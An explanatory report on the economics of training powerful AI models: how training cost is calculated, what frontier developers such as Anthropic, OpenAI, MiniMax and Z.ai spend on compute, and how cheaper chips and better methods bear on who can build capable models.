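# Who can afford to train a powerful AI model, and what that means for the balance of power

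## What training a model involves and how its cost is calculated

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training. A developer feeds the model a large body of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training the strongest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If training stays that expensive, a few states and large companies will control the best models. If it becomes cheap, or if anyone can rent the machines by the hour, many more governments, firms and private groups could build their own.

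Researchers appear to disagree about who can afford to train a powerful AI model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, so that only the best-funded organisations could pay for them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability would fall roughly a thousandfold within five years. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a survey of training costs, concludes that most approaches to AI development are much more accessible than the largest companies make out.

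The case for expecting powerful AI to spread usually takes the form of a chain with five premises:

1. Computing power gets cheaper to rent.
2. Computing power is the main thing a developer needs.
3. So a capable model comes within the reach of many actors.
4. So power spreads.
5. So the world becomes more stable (or, in the gloomier version, less).

The premises of this argument are of different kinds. The first is a claim about prices, and evidence from 2026 counts against it. Rents rose even for six-year-old chips, as Asianet Newsable reported in *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The second is a claim about engineering. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) base their analysis on computing power as a main determinant of what a model can do, but they warn that large training runs also require talented researchers and that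 access to chips is not enough on its own. The last two premises are political, and price data cannot settle them. The premises can also hold or fail separately. For example, rents could keep rising while capable models spread anyway because somebody gave one away. The sections below therefore test the premises in turn.

### From chips to a finished model

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images on screens, but Google makes its own AI chip, the TPU. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is a common reference point for comparing chips. The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is measured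 in FLOP per second, which is often confused with FLOP because the names are so similar.

The chips train a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. In pre-training, the first and usually the most compute-intensive stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce errors. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished answers. The developer then refines it in post-training, which may involve further training on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones.

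Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, has a separate cost and happens every time a user asks a question. Developers can easily split inference across many smaller sites, while training needs a cluster of thousands of chips in fast, constant communication, all working on the same model. The distinction between training and inference has become somewhat less clear because so-called reasoning models work through long intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computing power during inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to this and to better post-training. A developer who can afford to train such a model may still struggle to run it for many users.

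Companies spend heavily on training because of the scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment. When a developer increases the parameters, the data and the computing power together, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. The curve flattens, so each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the computing power used for the previous one. Prediction error is also only an indirect measure of what people care about. Pilz and colleagues point out that error falls continuously, whereas a practical ability such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly and is harder to foresee.

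A developer without a cluster can rent one. The largest suppliers are general cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out all kinds of computing and also build their own AI. Specialist companies known as "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe, almost exclusively rent out high-end GPUs for AI. Several began in cryptocurrency mining and already owned GPUs when that market declined. Verdict's *Neoclouds* puts their rates at between a half and a seventh of what the big providers charge. Neoclouds still depend partly on the big technology companies, since Microsoft and Meta are among their customers.

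Training produces a file of weights. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes this file, which anyone with enough chips can then download, run and alter. Developers of closed-weight models keep the file private and sell access through a website or a programming interface. The distinction matters for the third premise because users of an open-weight model pay nothing towards its training.

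### The cost of a training run

Calculating the cost of a training run starts with its FLOP count. For most language models, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only part of their network for each token, in which case only the active parameters count. This estimate is good enough for budgeting. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6%.

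The rest is a matter of how fast the chips work and what they cost per hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips have to move data through memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

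The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million on H100 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Each H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the run takes about 8 million GPU-hours.

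Halving utilisation to 17.5% doubles the training run to 16 million GPU-hours and its cost to $32 million. The second premise already looks too simple here, because a skilled team can train the same model for half of what a less skilled one pays. The rental price matters just as much. The $2 per GPU-hour used here is a round assumption, and Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price to $4.50 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

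| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 million | $11 million | $25 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $16 million | $36 million |
| 17.5% | 16.0 million | $32 million | $72 million |

Outsiders seldom know a developer's exact utilisation or chip rental price. For two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assumed a pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35% and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With those ranges, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. They also assumed much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers, so a developer who shifts work from pre-training to that stage pays more for each operation. Chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a team that can keep training stable at the lower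 precision pays about half as much per FLOP.

The number of chips determines whether the run is possible, but it does not appear in the formula. A single H100 would need more than 900 years to deliver 8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and that many H100s would need about five and a half months. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would finish in three weeks, if utilisation did not fall. The rent would be the same in each case, but a cluster of the required size has to be available.

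Any such figure has two further limits. First, rental prices are a poor guide to what an owner pays. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as estimates based on the wear on purchased hardware and its electricity. Second, the formula covers only the operations entered into it, normally those of the final training run. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) on counting training compute show what is usually included. Developers must count the computing power used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they later discarded, but may leave out exploratory research and failed experiments. They still have to pay for that work and for staff, and these expenses account for much of the gap between $16 million and the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs. Most of the rest comes from the size of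 the training run, since leading developers now use well over 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Capable models and frontier models

That last point shows that the third premise is ambiguous between capable models and frontier models. Here, a capable model is one that reaches a stated, fixed level of ability, however good other models become, while a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Similarly, in running, better shoes and training let more people run a mile in four minutes every year, but they don't increase the number who can finish a race in the top ten.

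A fixed compute threshold soon stops singling out the largest training runs, as the history of the 10²⁵ FLOP mark shows. In 2023 the largest known run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ was near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above the mark by April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, its median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from data for 2017 to 2023 and their numbers may well be wrong, but the contrast between them hardly depends on the details. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP only delays the problem, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above that level by 2026 and more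 than 200 by 2030.

Developers keep finding methods that get more out of the same amount of computing power, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, rather than to track a particular level of ability.

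Most of the disagreement over who can afford to train a powerful model comes from using "powerful" in two senses. Cottier and colleagues were writing about the frontier, which they define as the ten most compute-intensive models at the time of release, while CNAS was writing about a given level of capability. Both projections could come true in the same year. Heim and Pilz observe in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs contribute to both outcomes, because they let more groups reproduce what existing models can do and also help the largest investors push further ahead.

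An argument can go wrong if it establishes its third premise for capable models but draws its fourth as if the third were about frontier models. Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A criminal group that wants working malware only needs a model good enough to write it, even if better models exist. But a government that wants an advantage over a rival's cyber defences has to consider how its model compares with the best available, because the rival may be using a better one.

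## What the best models cost, from the final run to the whole laboratory

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* from 45 models, up from 41 in their original paper. At the central estimate, the cost doubles about every nine months and grows eightyfold in five years.

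Developing a model costs several times as much as its final training run, because the total also includes staff, experiments and failed runs. Many public arguments about how cheap or expensive AI has become go wrong by comparing the cost of one company's final run with another company's total development cost.

### The final run

Instead of multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, Cottier and colleagues prefer to treat the developer as an owner who uses up part of a machine's value. They start from the purchase price of the chips, the servers that hold them and the network between them. They assume that this hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year, because newer chips offer more speed for the money. The hardware cost of the run is the value that disappears while it lasts, which accountants call the amortised cost:

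hardware cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Suppose a chip, with its share of the servers and network, is worth $30,000 when training starts. Its value falls continuously at a yearly rate of 0.32, and a year has 8,760 hours, so each hour of training uses up about $1.10 of that value. Electricity, including the power for cooling the data centre, is an additional cost. Using this method, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost about $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

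Estimates from cloud prices come out about twice as high. Both methods include electricity and networking, but a cloud provider's list price also covers buildings, staff, hours when nobody rents the machines, and profit. The largest developers seldom pay that price, because they own their chips or have private agreements with a provider. The cloud method gives nearly the same growth rate, 2.6 times a year, so the choice of method has very little effect on the trend.

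A new entrant that buys its own hardware has to pay the full price up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. The owner can recover the difference only by using the chips for other work afterwards. At the average ratio of rental to amortised cost, renting hardware for the same run would have cost about $80 million. Renting therefore makes each run more expensive but removes most of the upfront capital requirement, provided that someone will rent out a cluster of that size.

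The growth rate is uncertain. Google's TPUs had no public purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their production cost. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raised the growth rate in the original sample to about 2.9 times a year. The trend line explains only 58% of the variation in cost between models. Their projection of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 extends that line from GPT-4's $40 million. Using the ends of the growth rate's confidence interval instead of the central estimate gives a range of about $560 million to $2.9 billion.

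Spending after the original data ends offers one rough check on the trend. Epoch AI, the research institute behind most of these estimates, calculated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The trend predicts about $220 million for a single frontier run in early 2025, or about $440 million at cloud prices. Since the $500 million covers more than one model, OpenAI's spending looks compatible with the trend, with no sign of a sudden acceleration.

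### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. Chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for the leading models. Halving the price of electricity would save a developer at most 3% of the total, although finding enough power in one place is a separate problem.

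The staff figure is the least certain of these. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each research paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model during its development, and valued a full year of work at about $330,000, including company shares. Without the shares, the staff portion falls to between 19% and 33%. A university or government laboratory, which has no shares to offer, would have to attract the same people some other way.

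To allow for experiments, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computing power of its final run. They had little evidence beyond the records of a few older models and some information about Meta's infrastructure. Newer evidence suggests a larger multiple. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu used these accounts to compare the companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing power for research and development (R&D).

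Denain and Wu took the total from the companies' accounts. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they took each published model's training compute from Epoch's database, or estimated it where the company had disclosed too little, and converted it into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental price. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model some months before releasing it. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values drawn from the ranges to see how much the result varied. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch's earlier estimate for 2024.

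| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai (Q3 2024 to Q2 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

All three multiples are above the range Cottier and colleagues assumed. The comparison is not exact, because a company's R&D budget includes basic research and models it never releases, while Cottier and colleagues wanted to count only the work that led to one model. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs, through debugging, failed jobs and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the money spent.

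Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide, and MiniMax's result shows why. Much of that result depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run they estimate cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. The top of that interval exceeds the $32 million implied for all of MiniMax's final runs. When they removed the Hailuo models from the final runs, MiniMax's share dropped to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

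MiniMax's total also seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending, which puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the quarter before. The twelve-month figure should be larger, so either the two count different things or one of them is wrong. If the twelve-month total is too low, the 22.6% share is overstated.

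Z.ai's total is also incomplete. It includes fees paid to outside suppliers but not the cost of the company's own machines, and its share would be below 12.3% if those were counted. MiniMax rented all of its R&D compute, so its total has no such gap. The company developed and released its own models without owning a research cluster, though it needed well over $100 million to do so.

Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai could pay for its R&D compute from sales. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax's R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025 cost 2.7 times its revenue of $53 million, and Z.ai's cost 6.8 times its revenue in the first half of the year. R&D compute made up 45% of MiniMax's total expenses and 59% of Z.ai's, while staff made up 15% and 23%. Investors paid the difference, so even a follower, which spends less than the leaders, needs investors willing to lose money for years.

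### What Anthropic's accounts disclose

The most detailed figures for a frontier developer come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published a prospectus for a share sale in late October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* called the prospectus the clearest view yet of how such companies pay for their models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. That spending reached $7.33 billion in 2025, more than half of all operating expenses, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reported $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, citing the amended filing.

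These sums pay for running Claude as well as creating it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and attributed $2.38 billion of that to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that free use of Claude accounted for at most $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish report, says the Financial Times arrived at a similar division. The report puts paying customers' share at about a quarter and assigns the rest to research and training. This somewhat overstates the research share, because free users and Anthropic's own staff also use computing power.

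These figures do not show what any single model cost, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool for all kinds of work and does not disclose how it decides the split. From the reported accounts, outsiders can only guess at the cost of the final run of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at Anthropic as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, they would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is the same order of magnitude as the projected billion-dollar run, but it would be spread over all the models then in preparation, and the $5.93 billion includes an unknown amount of internal use.

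The accounts rule out some of the larger claims. Cottier and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year and up to ten billion within the next two years. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's final runs for 2024 together cost about half a billion dollars. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the first half of 2026 was less than ten billion dollars, so it could not have paid for a run of that size in those six months.

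Outside estimates of company spending can also be far off. Before the prospectus appeared, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 computing costs were $6.8 billion and its total expenses $9.7 billion. The figures in the prospectus were $7.33 billion and $12.65 billion. The two totals may follow different accounting rules, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about estimates for companies that have published nothing comparable.

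The public still depends on such estimates for OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but does not separate training from other uses. Google is even harder to assess, because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, shares chips with a cloud business and many other products. Epoch's estimate of DeepMind's computing power ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and any estimate of its training costs would be at least as uncertain.

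Whole-company computing bills have grown faster than Cottier and colleagues' trend for final training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports a fourfold increase per year for Anthropic and a threefold increase for OpenAI. Part of the extra growth comes from serving more customers, and part comes from scarcity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. That purchase helped push the company back into an operating loss, even though its quarterly revenue had risen to $17 billion, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

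Anthropic is nevertheless in a much better position to pay than the two Chinese companies. Its research, training and internal use took at least 36% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from slightly more than 100% a year earlier. It can also raise much more money than followers can. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. MiniMax's R&D compute for a year cost about a four-hundredth of that. Staying at the frontier has therefore become more expensive in absolute terms, but a company that already has customers can finance it more easily than before.

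### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2

Two figures from China are surprisingly low by comparison. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, published in December 2024, gives a training cost of $5.576 million. Press reports in November 2025 put the cost of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million.

DeepSeek got its number by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do this in the stated GPU-hours, each chip had to sustain about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for training a language model. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the chips needed to reach a smaller share of their maximum speed than that.

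The hourly price is more open to dispute. At $3 an hour the same run would cost $8.4 million, and at Nebius's $4.50, $12.5 million. Even the highest of these estimates is far below the roughly $80 million that GPT-4's final run would have cost on rented hardware, partly because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling.

The costs left out of the $5.576 million are larger than any error in the price. DeepSeek's own report excludes the earlier research and the experiments on the model's design and data. If V3's final run had taken the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, not counting salaries. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek is not in the sample and its research also served other models. OpenAI's $5 billion R&D budget is about 900 times the cost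 of V3's final run, but most of that ratio comes from comparing a whole R&D budget with a single training run.

The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 has weaker support. It came from an unnamed source, and Moonshot's founders said that it was not an official number and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost. It could still be the cost of a final pre-training run. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and rental price, this would cost between $3.6 million and $17 million, so a cost of $4.6 million would require high utilisation and low rental prices. The press reports were about a later version of K2 with additional training in reasoning, which would cost more.

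A team that already has the method, the data and a cluster can therefore probably do a training run like V3's for less than $10 million at 2024 prices. A government or firm that starts with none of these should expect to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including the cost of staff and of serving users, judging by the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Whether followers can skip the experiments

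Denain and Wu also consider an argument that would make the low figures more significant. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas at increasing scale because nobody knows which will work. A follower can read the leader's papers, pick up rumours, study how the finished model behaves or train on its outputs. Even just knowing that something is possible helps the follower decide where to concentrate its effort. It should therefore need fewer experiments and can put more of its computing budget into final runs.

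OpenAI's ratio implies that a follower that skipped every experiment could repeat the leader's final runs with only about a tenth of the leader's R&D compute. No company in the comparison comes close to skipping them all. MiniMax best fits the argument that followers need fewer experiments, and Anthropic has accused it of large-scale training on Claude's outputs, but it still spent about $3.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. Z.ai was also well behind the frontier, but the share of its R&D compute that went into final runs was close to OpenAI's.

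Three companies would be too few to settle the matter even if their figures were exact, because they differ in too many other ways. OpenAI's numbers are for 2024, while the others run into 2025. MiniMax makes video models as well as language models, and without the Hailuo video models, its share is close to those of the other two. A small budget can also raise the share, since a company with $141 million to spend cannot run experiments on OpenAI's scale, whether or not it can copy others' work.

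The share spent on final runs is an indirect measure of what followers save. Two companies could both spend 12% on final runs while one reached the same ability for a tenth of the money. A follower might also spend its savings on more experiments to catch up faster, which would hide the saving. A better test would compare the total R&D compute that a leader and a follower each needed to reach the same level of ability. It would also track one follower over several years. If the argument is right, experiments should take up more of the follower's budget as it approaches the frontier and finds fewer results to borrow.

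## Why a given ability gets cheaper while the best gets dearer

A follower also saves money by waiting, even if it can't borrow anyone's results. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Meanwhile, the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year.

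### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. A developer turns money into computing work, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips, and then turns computing work into a model, with a result that depends on its methods. In symbols:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h gives the number of operations it buys, and f_a gives the performance p that those operations produce, measured, for example, by accuracy on a test. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a, so the same investment yields a higher p each year.

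Suppose $10 million bought a score of 70 last year and buys 75 now. This gain in ability for a fixed budget is the performance effect. Because the score falls smoothly as spending falls, some amount below $10 million must now buy exactly 70. This drop in the money needed for a fixed level of ability is the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects come from the same shift of the curve up and to the left.

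Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first derived these two effects for data, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They concluded that it was only partly right to expect companies with little data to catch up with the giants once methods needed fewer examples. An improvement that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand. An efficiency gain can even increase market concentration for a time. If a self-driving car is worthless until it meets a safety standard, and a new method enables only two companies to meet it, those two get the whole market.

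Pilz and colleagues follow three developers over time: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain new ability. As chips and methods improve, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the same improvements have taken the large investor well past that ability, and it has probably discovered new abilities that nobody else can reproduce yet.

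This simple version assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, all three get every improvement immediately, and nobody uses a model somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. The large investor's lead grows if its budget rises faster than the others' or if it keeps its methods secret. A published model gives the individual an ability before they could afford to train a model that has it.

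### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Pilz and colleagues cite an older finding that it doubled about every two years, or grew about 40% a year, which is within Epoch's interval.

The improvement comes in spurts. It ran at only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled over the following year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. A buyer who has to spend between two generations therefore gets little of the long-run average improvement.

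Epoch's figures are based on purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets. They are a poor guide for anyone who rents chips, because rents can rise while new chips become better value for buyers. They also show uneven gains. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100, but Epoch priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what Nvidia charges its customers. A company that designs its own chips keeps much of that difference, while a small developer that rents TPUs also pays Google's margin.

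### How fast methods improve

The most cited estimate of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates range from about the same rate to twenty times that rate.

Several of them are near the bottom of that range. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions in many subjects, to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient between the study's first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart.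 This is roughly a 3.5-fold gain per year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of running a finished model through a benchmark fell five- to tenfold a year for a given score. Gundlach and colleagues then restricted the comparison to open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware to estimate how much of the fall came from better methods. Their estimate, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), was again about threefold a year. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

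The high figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute. On that trend, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate includes improvements in post-training, whereas Ho and colleagues looked mainly at pre-training.

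Much of the disagreement comes from comparing an average with a record. Mertens and colleagues' data contain both. The smallest training run sufficient to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, shrank 50-fold among the ten major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over little more than two years, that is roughly 6-fold and 50-fold a year. The trend among record holders is bound to fall faster than the trend among typical models. It also includes models that were tuned to the test, or trained on the outputs of a stronger model whose developer had already paid part of the cost.

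For a new entrant, the threefold rate is the safer assumption because it describes what an ordinary developer gains from methods that everyone can use. An exceptional team might do much better. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less training compute than others for the same result. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th, so a developer cannot count on repeating its best result.

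These numbers are all imprecise. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the annual fall is several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a follower's progress depends heavily on whether good training data are published or kept private.

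### Whether small budgets get the same gains

The size of an efficiency gain can depend on the training budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had found for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed well-known innovations one at a time, and measured how much more computing power each model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding the gains other researchers had reported from better data, from better ways of dividing text into tokens, and from networks that use only some of their parameters at a time still left the total below a factor of 100.

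The missing gains appeared in experiments that varied the size of the models. Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, replaced an older type called LSTMs after 2017. They were 7.9 times more efficient than LSTMs at a fairly high prediction error and 29 times more efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to the typical computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The remaining innovations raised the total gain to about 3,400-fold, still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000.

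This is a very long extrapolation. The largest of their networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve, which is uncertain because few researchers have tried to optimise LSTMs at scale. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. If the direction is right, better methods raise performance more at higher levels of investment, and the largest spenders get most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware did.

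But a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, a million dollars buys about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly fifty times the budget at which the estimated gain was 3,400-fold. A company with a million dollars to spend has therefore already benefited from these discoveries, and the people who missed most of the benefit are hobbyists and poorly funded university groups. The finding is more worrying for the future, because everyone now uses Transformers and nobody can gain again by switching to them. A rate of progress measured from 2012 may therefore overstate the gains left for a developer who starts today.

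### A $100 million ability on a $1 million budget

Suppose that training a model with some ability costs $100 million today. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before a developer with $1 million can afford it. If methods improve by a factor g_a each year and chips by a factor g_h, this takes

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(g_a × g_h)

If better methods cut the cost 3-fold a year and better chips cut it another 1.4-fold, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and the wait is 3.2 years. The table also shows what a frontier run would cost by then, assuming that cost starts at $100 million and grows 2.4-fold a year.

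| Methods, per year | Chips per dollar, per year | Wait for the $1 million budget | Frontier run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | no gain | 4.2 years | $3.9 billion |
| 3× | 1.4× | 3.2 years | $1.7 billion |
| 6× | 1.4× | 2.2 years | $660 million |
| 16× | 1.4× | 1.5 years | $370 million |
| 60× | 1.4× | 1.0 year | $250 million |

The estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by a factor of twenty, but the wait varies only between about one year and four because it depends on the logarithm of the rate of improvement. As long as efficiency keeps improving at a rate within this range, the dispute over methods hardly matters to a government that wants to know whether a dangerous ability will still be rare in 2035, though it matters a great deal to one that needs to know whether it has twelve months or forty to prepare.

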